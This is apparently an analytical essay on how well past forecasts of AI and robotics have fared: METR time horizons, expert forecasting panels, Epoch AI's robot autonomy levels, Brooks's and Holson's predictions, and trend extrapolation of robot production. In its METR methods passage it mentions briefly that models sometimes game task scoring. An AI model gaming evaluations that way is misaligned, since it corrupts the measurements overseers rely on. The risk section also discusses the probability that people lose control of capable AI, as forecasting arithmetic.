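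The exact score will depend on METR's methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times change by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the time horizons themselves are less certain. For example, accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks lengthens the models' time horizons by 28–47%. That would raise May's result to between 4.0 and 4.6 hours, already above the forecast. The question needs a rule for what happens if METR changes its tasks or methods before the end of the year.

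These LEAP results also overstate how often the panel underestimates progress, because a forecast that is too low can be proven wrong years before its deadline, while one that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline arrives. The median expert expected that by 2030 generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours and autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. Either number may be too high, but nobody can show that in 2026. The XPT study has less of this problem because the institute scored all the questions that had come due, including those where progress was slow.

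### Too slow on AI, or only on benchmarks?

The misses could mean that forecasters underestimate AI in general, or only its test scores, which may rise much faster than its ability to do ordinary work.

There is good evidence that AI models perform differently on tests and in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI ability. METR's November tests included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

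In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI to estimate how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80%. For the same models, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. For the best model on 1 September, Naam derives 26.7 hours on METR's scale from other benchmark scores. The corresponding figures for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

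Part of the gap may come from staff assigning impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison. If 15% of assignments were impossible, a model that completed 90% of the others, however short they were, would succeed only 76.5% of the time overall and so could never reach 80%. Agents are also getting better at real work. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

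Even a large gap between tests and work would not show that forecasters had predicted work correctly, because their forecasts could be too low for both. We would need to compare their forecasts about work with what happened, and the main LEAP forecasts of that kind do not come due until 2030.

The Millennium Prize result also counts against the idea that forecasters are wrong only about benchmarks. Navier–Stokes was a real unsolved problem, and nobody had written it to test AI. But like the benchmarks, it has an answer that a computer can check, and developers can train AI on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tasks with checkable answers. Their record on work that needs judgement and on how AI changes institutions is still mostly unknown.

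### Whether to correct the risk estimates

Superforecasters gave about 10% to AI results that happened. They also gave low probabilities to many dramatic events in the XPT that did not happen, and those forecasts scored well. A robot takeover would be a dramatic event that depended on AI progress, so their poor record on AI supports raising their risk estimates, while their good record on rare events supports keeping them low. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply those estimates by ten because of the AI results alone.

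A more careful correction separates the probability that sufficiently capable AI arrives from the probability that people lose control if it does. If forecasters generally underestimate the speed of AI progress, the probability of arrival should rise. As a rough guide to the size of this effect, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070, so certainty that AGI will arrive by then would raise the estimate to above 1.5%.

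Faster progress can also raise or lower the probability of losing control if capable AI arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives capable AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2046 and thinks people would lose control in 2% of such cases. The overall risk is 0.8%. After seeing the results of 2026, the forecaster raises the chance of arrival to 70%, which increases the risk to 1.4%. If the forecaster also decides that AI systems have been easier to control than expected at this level of ability, and lowers the 2% to 1%, the risk falls to 0.7%. If faster progress instead seems to leave too little time for safety work, and the forecaster raises the 2% to 4%, the risk rises to 2.8%.

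If forecasters underestimate the speed of progress only on benchmarks, there is much less reason to change the probability of arrival. Someone who had already raised a risk estimate because of high test scores might even lower it after learning how poorly the scores predict ordinary work, though an estimate made without the scores would need no such correction.

Errors about when capable AI will arrive also explain only part of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. If the sceptics' error about AI progress had made their estimate ten times too low, correcting it would raise it only to 1.2%. Most of the remaining gap would have to come from different views about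 what capable AI systems would do and whether people could stop them, and no benchmark forecast has tested those views.

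## Comparing earlier robot forecasts with the robots of 2026

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI in recent years, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Forecasts about robots have a different record. Several roboticists predicted when robots would gain particular abilities, and enough time has passed to start checking those forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

Krüger and Dolriis published their article on 18 April 2018, so about 43% of their twenty years had passed by December 2026. Nobody can score the conclusion that robots will not be human-like until 2038. But the four technical reasons described the robots of 2018, and we can check whether those descriptions are still true. It helps to define the possible verdicts first:

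- Holding: the description still fits robots in everyday use, and laboratories have not found a way around the problem.
- Weakened: laboratories have found a way around part of the problem, but dependable products have not.
- Overtaken: products in regular use have passed the limit.

A human-like robot would need all four abilities, so the conclusion about human likeness holds as long as one of the four obstacles remains. But a premise that holds in 2026 may still fail before 2038, and its holding so far is only weak evidence that it will last. Suppose an optimist gave human-like hands a 60% chance of arriving by 2038 and a sceptic gave them 5%, with each probability spread evenly over the twenty years. The absence of such hands so far favours the sceptic by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 (0.98 / 0.74). The ratio would be even lower if the optimist had expected most of the progress in the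 2030s.

### What robots can do without human control

In February 2026 the research organization Epoch AI published a detailed check of robot skills, Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026). It covers robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow scripts or a remote operator. For each of 14 tasks, Rivière and Denain looked at whichever robot did it best, humanoid or not, and placed the task on a five-level scale:

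| Level | What robots have done | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
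| Pilot deployment | Real work in a limited area or role | Transporting a person inside a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven value | Picking and placing varied items, manoeuvring underwater |

None of the six household tasks had reached a pilot. All three navigation tasks had reached at least a pilot, because small errors matter less when a robot only has to move. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it would miss a glass it was reaching for.

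A video of a robot doing a chore may show only part of the task, as with taking out the trash. Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus picked up a bag, opened the lid of an outdoor bin and dropped the bag in, all inside a training warehouse. A one-armed wheeled robot from Loki Robotics carried a bag out of a building by elevator, taking about ten times as long as a person would. Neither robot closed the bag or took it out of an indoor bin.

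Robots are further along with laundry. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, but harder items such as jeans with only 75%. They also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Dyna Robotics has had more success with simpler items. One of its robots folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, and its commercial service folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months.

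The difference between 95% and 99.4% success matters more when a robot has to handle many items in a row. If failures are independent, a robot with a 95% success rate per item gets through a basket of 20 without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one with a 99.4% rate does so 89% of the time.

Robots perform best in places that people have arranged to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles warehouse goods from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems like this succeed more than 99% of the time.

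Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain do not consider this the main obstacle, partly because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person can match the person's eight-hour shift, but one ten times slower cannot. Speed matters less at home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds laundry.

They see the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, rooms and tasks without extensive retraining. Most demonstrations feature a robot that engineers have trained for one task in one setting. A factory can keep its surroundings the same for years, but a home robot would be of little use if it had to be retrained whenever its owner bought new pans.

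### Where the 88% failure rate comes from

Articles often report that robots fail at 88% of household tasks. The number comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of AI. In a 2025 competition on the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, the best team's software fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. The best score with partial credit for completed steps was 26%.

BEHAVIOR-1K runs in a simulated house, so the figure does not measure how often physical robots fail. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as success in 12% of "real household tasks". *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, another simulated benchmark.

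Robots' reported success rates are 12%, 89% or 99%, depending on the test. These figures are consistent because folding identical napkins is much easier than completing a long and varied chore. Anyone who quotes a success rate should name the test and say whether it used physical robots and what counted as success.

### Humanoid cleaners in late 2026

Humanoid robots began to clean private homes for money in the second half of 2026. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that believes humanoid robots can cope with cluttered rooms, and *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Euronews, 2026) gives a price of €26 an hour. In *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026), a customer said that Tau Robotics' $30-an-hour housekeeper did a solid job, though a human operator was controlling it remotely.

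A remotely controlled robot provides evidence about hardware, but not about autonomy. If a person can clean a home acceptably using a robot's cameras and hands, the hands are good enough for that job, and the robot's limitation is its ability to control them. However, one satisfied customer is weak evidence, and cleaning requires less finger dexterity than sewing or nursing.

Chinese companies also want to put robots in homes. According to *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a company in Wuhan planned to lend 100 humanoid robots to households from the third quarter of the year. The company's promotional video shows a robot making a bed and cooking tomatoes with eggs. People's Daily Online's *Future home helpers* (2026) reports that humanoid robots folded clothes and tidied desks at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. An announced trial and a trade-fair demonstration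 provide little evidence of how often the robots succeed without help.

In October, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that the robot Tiangong Ultra had run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But no robot could reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket and sorting the clothes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Laundry is harder for robots because a shirt changes shape whenever they touch it, whereas a running track is predictable.

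### Benjie Holson's challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to using a key and buttoning a dress shirt. He expected robots to complete a few of the easiest within two months and thought the hardest might take 12 to 18 months.

Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots washed windows, spread peanut butter and used a dog poop bag. Holson had chosen several tasks because they seemed to require a sense of force, but the robots had no force sensors. Instead, a camera near the fingers recorded how the rubber fingertips and the object bent, and software estimated the force from the images.

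Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Both figures are minimums, so Holson may expect home robots later than 2032.

The robots were still unreliable. Rivière and Denain report that they succeeded about 52% of the time on average across these tasks. One robot took about five times as long as a person would to unlock a door. It turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock, and the company did not show it opening any other door.

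A robot with a 52% success rate can easily be filmed succeeding. If attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.48³), but only about a 1 in 700 chance of completing ten such tasks in a row.

### The four technical premises

By the definitions above, the premises of 2018 stand as follows:

| Premise | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Robot hands are clumsy or fragile | Holding |
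| Artificial touch is far worse than human touch | Weakened |
| Nobody knows how to control hands in a human-like way | Weakened |
| Speech and object recognition work well only in fairly controlled surroundings | Overtaken |

Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since 1992, makes a strong case that the premise about hands still holds. The usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. A possible exception comes from the battery maker CATL, which claims that its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. Even if that is right, the claim covers only one task on a production line.

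The description of artificial touch is also still accurate. Holson calls touch sensors expensive, delicate and far behind cameras. But Krüger and Dolriis also wrote that complex manipulation requires a sense of touch like that of human skin. The peanut butter and key tasks are evidence against this, since robots can apparently do some delicate work with cameras alone. A camera can't see inside a pocket, though, so it is unknown how much more robots can do without touch sensors.

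On control, Krüger and Dolriis pointed out that scientists did not understand how children learn to use their hands. Engineers have made progress without that knowledge. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model to imitate the recorded movements. The models have usually already been trained on a broad range of text, images or other robots' movements. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models each trained for a single task, in 1,800 physical trials and 47,000 simulated ones. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

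However, robot control is still fragile. Holson warns that a robot may fail if someone changes the table, the lighting or the sock, and that each step towards more general skill seems to need about ten times as much data.

Rapid progress in general-purpose AI may carry over to robots, though so far only in part. Anthropic tested general-purpose models as supervisors of software that moves robot arms, and the newer models were better at recognizing when a movement would fail. The arms still did worse overall with a supervising model than without one, but the strongest models helped with tasks that the arm software could not do by itself.

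The premise about recognition has proved the least accurate. Stanford HAI reports that by late 2025 Waymo had about 2,500 driverless taxis making around 450,000 trips a week in several American cities. City streets are uncontrolled surroundings, and recognizing pedestrians there demands very high performance. Speech recognition has also become common in phones, cars and televisions.

Robots need more than recognition to deal with people. Safely supporting an elderly person getting out of bed, for example, also requires sensing and controlling force, and Brooks sees no robot that could do it. As of 2026, the forecast that robots will not be human-like therefore still holds, mainly because their hands and sense of touch fall short of those of humans.

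The fifth reason given in 2018 was that people might decide not to build such robots. At least two dozen companies and institutes are now working on humanoid robots or their software, so there is no sign yet of general restraint.

### The care robots that were due by 2022

Krüger and Dolriis hoped that robots from their SMOOTH project would be working in care homes by 2022. The project ended in January 2021 with a prototype. *The SMOOTH-Robot*, by Krüger, Fischer and colleagues, places the prototype at level 5–6 of a technology readiness scale on which level 9 means ready for the market.

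The team tested the three planned jobs with mixed results:

- Moving laundry and waste: in the care-home trial, a person had to put a wooden model of a bin on the robot. A later version lifted the bin itself, but in a university corridor.
- Guiding residents: the robot led a resident of a care centre in Køge 25 metres to the dining room. It matched its speed to the resident's, and could choose jokes to fit the remaining distance.
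- Offering drinks: the pandemic kept the team out of care homes, so they tested this job in a university meeting area. There, 59% of the people whom the robot addressed accepted its first offer.

Christiansen (2021) reports in *SDU puts eyes and ears on the robot* that the robot had not yet moved to commercial use in August 2021. By then the team was considering other jobs, such as mowing grass in cemeteries and clearing canteen tables. These accounts describe trials rather than regular service, so the hope for 2022 was very probably not met. The pandemic partly excuses this, but even though the team had deliberately chosen easy tasks and left out robot arms, the robot was still several steps from being a product.

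The same researchers were too pessimistic about cars. They wrote in their 2021 paper that fully autonomous cars seemed realistic only in "a much more distant future". About four years later, Waymo's taxis were carrying hundreds of thousands of passengers a week, although remote staff still help the cars. Roboticists can evidently be too optimistic about one technology and too pessimistic about a related one.

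Krüger repeated the long-range forecast in Computer Weekly's *Danish researchers develop a socially aware robot*, published after the project ended. He says there that humanoid or cognitive robots are unlikely "in the next two decades". That period ends in 2041 at the earliest, three years after the period in the 2018 article. He also expected commercial use of robots like SMOOTH within two to five years, which should soon be possible to check.

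The word "humanoid" makes the new forecast harder to judge than the old one. Robots with a head, two arms and two legs are already on sale, but the forecast still holds if "humanoid" means a robot that understands people and responds as they do.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. These are some of the predictions about robots and AI, with the latest review from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*:

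| Ability | Prediction in 2018 | State in January 2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Better suction grippers, very slow progress on jointed hands |
| Moving around almost any US home, including steps | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030 | No demonstration in a cluttered home with even a single step |
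| Helping elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Demonstrations of single tasks only |
| Carrying a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No demonstration, and use this decade now looks unlikely |
| Conversation with long-term context and no obvious patterns | Lab demonstration not before 2023, in use by 2025 | Fluent conversation, but no lasting memory |

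Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic", although many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic. His conclusion depends on how we read "no earlier than". Taken literally, a prediction of "no earlier than 2025" is correct if the event has not happened by 2026, or even by 2100. Brooks counts it as too optimistic because he expected the event to follow fairly soon after the date.

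On the literal reading, none of the robot abilities in the table arrived before the year Brooks named. Most studies of old forecasts lack this kind of evidence, which shows what happened after an informed person ruled something out for a stated period. But the sample is tiny, Brooks chose the predictions and scores them himself, and the periods that have ended are much shorter than twenty years.

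Brooks thinks many forecasters go wrong by assuming that research ideas, hype, large-scale use of a technology and economic change all move at the same speed. A new laboratory result can appear within months, but a product takes longer because it has to become safe and affordable, and its customers have to change how they work.

Large-scale use can sometimes happen quickly. Brooks did not foresee that SpaceX would increase its total number of Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, from 46 to 582. The rocket was already dependable when that growth began, unlike household robots today.

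In 2025 Brooks added a prediction for the following decade: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." Companies such as Tesla and Figure want to train robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks's main argument is that these videos don't record what the fingers feel or how hard they press.

Supporters of this approach point out that learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. Brooks replies that engineers first prepared the data in ways that suited each problem. Speech systems, for example, start with a signal processed using methods from the telephone industry, which had already worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech. Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data for robot hands and trying to learn the wrong thing from it.

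Holson's challenges count partly against this argument, because robots did several tasks by sight that had seemed to need touch. But Brooks's prediction is about hands in real use, and it is hard to prove wrong because it would still hold if robot hands improved markedly but remained far worse than human ones. A more precise version would name a set of tasks, a success rate and a price, such as 12 of Holson's 15 tasks, done in an unfamiliar home with a 99% success rate by a robot that costs less than a car.

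Brooks also has a commercial interest. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked why it makes them when humanoid robots will soon take over most human jobs. The optimists have far more money at stake, and their forecasts need scoring too. Brooks cites one from the head of a humanoid robot company, who expects such robots in 10% of American homes by 2030.

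### From a demonstration to a product

Brooks sees little progress in the robot hands that people can buy, while Holson was astonished by what robots did within three months. Both can be right, because Holson's challenges required a robot to do something once on video, while most of Brooks's predictions require products that work day after day.

Holson makes the same distinction. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride until 2024. If household robots took as long to get from the demonstrations of late 2025 to a product, they would go on sale in about 2040, after the original claim's 2038 deadline but before the 2046 deadline of a claim made today. One case is a poor basis for a date, and home robots could take less time because dropping a sock is less serious than crashing a car. But a heavy humanoid robot could fall on a child, and both Brooks and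 Holson regard balance as a serious safety problem.

It is hard to make a useful robot dependable because it does so many tasks. A robot that does 30 small tasks a day with a 99% success rate fails about once every three days. At 99.9%, it fails about once a month, which an owner might accept if the failures are harmless.

Even products in regular use can rely on people customers never see. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars could treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes sent requests for a human to confirm this, and so many requests came in at once that cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays people about $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. A forecaster who expects "driverless taxis" or "robot cleaners" by some date should therefore say how much human help is allowed.

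Brooks's and Holson's forecasts could also both be right. A slow robot with simple grippers that folded laundry dependably in 2032 would be useful at home even if its hands were much worse than a person's. Only a robot on sale before 2036 with near-human dexterity would refute Brooks. If Brooks is right, engineers would have about two years after 2036 to reach human-like hands before the 2038 deadline, but about ten before 2046.

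### Will robots be smarter than humans by 2029?

The British roboticist Alan Winfield has argued that robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029. That is three years away, but whether he is right may depend on what "smarter" means. Stanford HAI reports that leading AI models match or exceed people on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. Figure has connected its humanoid robots to OpenAI's models to help them keep track of what they are doing. A robot like that could answer a physics question that its owner can't, but fail at a simple physical task such as picking up a fork.

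If "smarter" means better at exams, a robot that runs a leading AI model may already qualify. If it means at least as capable as a person at everything that takes intelligence, including coping with an unfamiliar kitchen, Winfield's forecast seems correct so far.

Other reassurances can't be scored as forecasts. Researchers were already telling the public in 2013 that no robot had ever risen up against people. That was true and still is, but it describes the past and contains no prediction that could be checked by a given date.

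## Extending AI and robot production trends over twenty years

The forecasts by Brooks and Holson were personal judgements. A forecaster can instead measure how fast something has been changing and extend the trend to 2038 or 2046. This method has a fairly good record. In Mullins's data, extending a numerical trend succeeded more often than asking experts, and individual participants in the XPT did not beat it. But many of the quantities in those tests changed slowly. The length of task that AI can complete and the number of humanoid robots built each year both double within months, and at that pace a small misjudgement leads to a very large error over twenty years.

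### Fitting a trend and estimating its error

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Constant percentage growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster takes the logarithm of each past value, finds the average yearly change and extends the line.

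Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of this method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They put themselves at dates in the past, made forecasts from the data available then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model is:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock of typical size K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The gain from an unusually good year is permanent because the next year starts from the new level, whereas in an ordinary straight-line fit the cost should return to the line. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

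For a forecast t years ahead, using m past yearly steps, the variance of the error is:

K² × (t + t²/m)

The t inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and the t²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because an error in the yearly rate adds up every year. When the forecast covers more years than the historical record, the misjudged drift is the larger source of error.

METR's record of AI ability begins in 2019, which gives about seven yearly steps. With m = 7, the bracketed term in the variance formula is 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 at one year and 20 + 400/7 = 77.1 at twenty years. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so even if the trend never breaks, the error at twenty years is √(77.1 / 1.14), or about 8.2, times as large as at one year. A 34-year record would reduce this ratio to about 5.5.

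The errors are in logarithms, so on an ordinary scale they are factors that multiply or divide the forecast. For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimate a K of 0.24 and a drift of −0.50 a year. With seven years of data, the typical error would be a factor of 1.3 after one year and 8 after twenty. Over those twenty years, the trend would cut the cost about 22,000-fold, so even a forecast wrong by a factor of 8 would get the direction and rough scale of the change right.

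There are three reasons to expect larger errors for AI and robots. Good years tend to follow good years, which makes long-range errors bigger than the simple formula implies. Technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks. Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement, so their results apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper.

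Nuclear and solar power show why that selection matters. Both came into use in the late 1950s. By 2013 the inflation-adjusted price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in 1960 had no long record of either technology from which to predict this divergence. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but they found the breaks too small and rare to make forecasting useless.

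Some forecasters predict costs from total production instead of time, on the theory that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. This method is a poor check on forecasts based on time because, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the two usually err in the same direction by a similar amount.

### How METR measures AI ability

AI ability has no natural unit like dollars per watt. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed one, the time that people need for a task. METR calculates this task time horizon as follows:

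1. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
3. A model attempts each task six times. Staff check for runs in which it gamed the scoring.
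4. METR fits a curve for that model, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
5. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.
6. METR plots the leading models' time horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

A model with a time horizon of two hours usually finishes a two-hour task much sooner than a person would, so the figure does not measure how long the model works alone. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, instead of being 50% on each. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

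*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the 50% and 80% time horizons have doubled at almost the same rate, but that the 80% horizon lags by about two doublings, making it about a quarter as long. On METR's type of curve, the odds of success therefore halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours would have odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 2 (33%) on an eight-hour one.

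The same curve would put this model's 99% time horizon at 1/99 of its 50% horizon, or about two and a half minutes. If time horizons double every seven months, models would reach 99% reliability on a task almost four years after reaching 50%. METR does not publish a 99% figure because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately, so this calculation extrapolates beyond the evidence. It is still a reason not to assume that an institution could hand over a task because a model completes it half the time.

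### The latest values and their weaknesses

These are some of the time horizons since 2025:

| Model | Date of result | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures are task lengths at a 50% success rate. The last, from the report Faisal relays, has no stated success rate and is based on a new set of tasks. The doubling time has also fallen, from about seven months between 2019 and 2025 to 3.6 months.

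METR has weak evidence of how long its longest tasks take people. When it enlarged its set of tasks in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler calculates that every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, which could distort the trend itself. Outsiders do not have the data to check this.

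Multiplying task length by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that it does. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the growth in time horizons may reflect models passing through this easier range.

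That cannot explain the growth in 2026, which occurred on tasks many hours long. By then, though, METR's older tests could no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

### Small changes in the doubling time

Suppose that the best models can now do tasks that take a person 40 hours. The table extends this at the long-run pace and at the latest one, counting 2,000 hours as a working year:

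| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | 3 working weeks | 10 working weeks |
| Late 2031 | 8 working years | 2,100 working years |
| Late 2038 | 31,000 working years | 22 billion working years |
| Late 2046 | 420 million working years | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ working years |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 3 after one year, which is a usable range, but by a factor of more than five billion after twenty years.

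Over twenty years, lengthening a seven-month doubling time by just 10% cuts the result to about a ninth. The margin of under 10% that ErnestScribbler found is therefore reassuringly small for a forecast of next year, but not for a twenty-year forecast.

Errors in the level matter far less. If every time horizon is really 2.3 times shorter, a trend that doubles every seven months reaches any given length about eight months later. Naam found 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between METR's scale and real work. If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on the tests, those gaps would mean a lag of about three years, which is modest in a forecast for 2046. More importantly, Naam found that the gap widened from June to October, as OpenAI's figure for real work rose much more slowly than the extended METR trend. If that continued, the delay would keep growing, but four months of data from one company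 are too few to establish a trend.

Measuring tasks by how long they take a person would also stop making sense long before 2046. A working life lasts perhaps 80,000 hours, and at these two rates the measure would pass that length in early 2030 or in spring 2033. METR could not time anyone on a longer task, and estimates of how long one person would take would mean little. The figures for 2038 and 2046 are arithmetically correct but do not describe any ability that a machine could have.

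### Software tasks, physical work and power

METR's trend covers clearly specified tasks that a computer can score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole. It compares the time its tasks take humans to the time a new employee or freelance contractor would need, since people who already know a project often work faster. For these reasons, METR rejects the idea that AI with an eight-hour time horizon could automate all jobs.

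Progress might be equally fast in other fields but start from a lower level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of tasks, including self-driving and computer use. The trends were also exponential, but the time horizons differed widely, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The time a task takes a person is a particularly poor guide to its difficulty when the task is physical, because robots still struggle with jobs that people do in seconds, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. A model that can do a week's worth of programming may therefore be unable to direct a robot through ten minutes of housework.

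The time horizon is an even poorer guide to a model's power. In METR's tests, a person chooses the task, provides the computer and decides what counts as success. Nobody tries to stop the model partway through, and finishing the task gives it no authority over anyone. A longer time horizon could make a model more useful to someone seeking power, or better able to seek power itself, but the tests do not measure either effect.

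### Robot production in 2025

Physical robots need factories, so production figures bear directly on claims about armies of machines. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated the output of five types of robot for Epoch AI. The last column below extends their doubling times for another twenty years:

| Type | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Yearly output in 2045 on the same trend |
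|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 1.4 trillion |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 3.1 million |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.7 billion |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 2.5 billion |

In 2025, factories built about 36 robot arms for every humanoid. If these trends continued, in 2045 they would build about six billion humanoids for every arm, and about two million humanoids for every person now alive. Nobody would believe that result, yet every row uses the same arithmetic, so judging how far a trend can go requires something other than the arithmetic.

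### Saturation and the choice of starting point

Growth slows when buyers have enough of a product or when makers run short of something they need. The usual model is an S-shaped curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. The early part gives almost no information about where the curve will level off.

Suppose humanoid production will level off at 100 million a year. After three years of growth from 16,000, it would reach 1.01 million, compared with 1.02 million on an exponential trend, a difference too small to detect in real production figures. After six years it would reach 40 million, compared with 66 million on the exponential trend, and after twenty years 100 million, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁶. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data. It has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would produce very different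 estimates of the ceiling.

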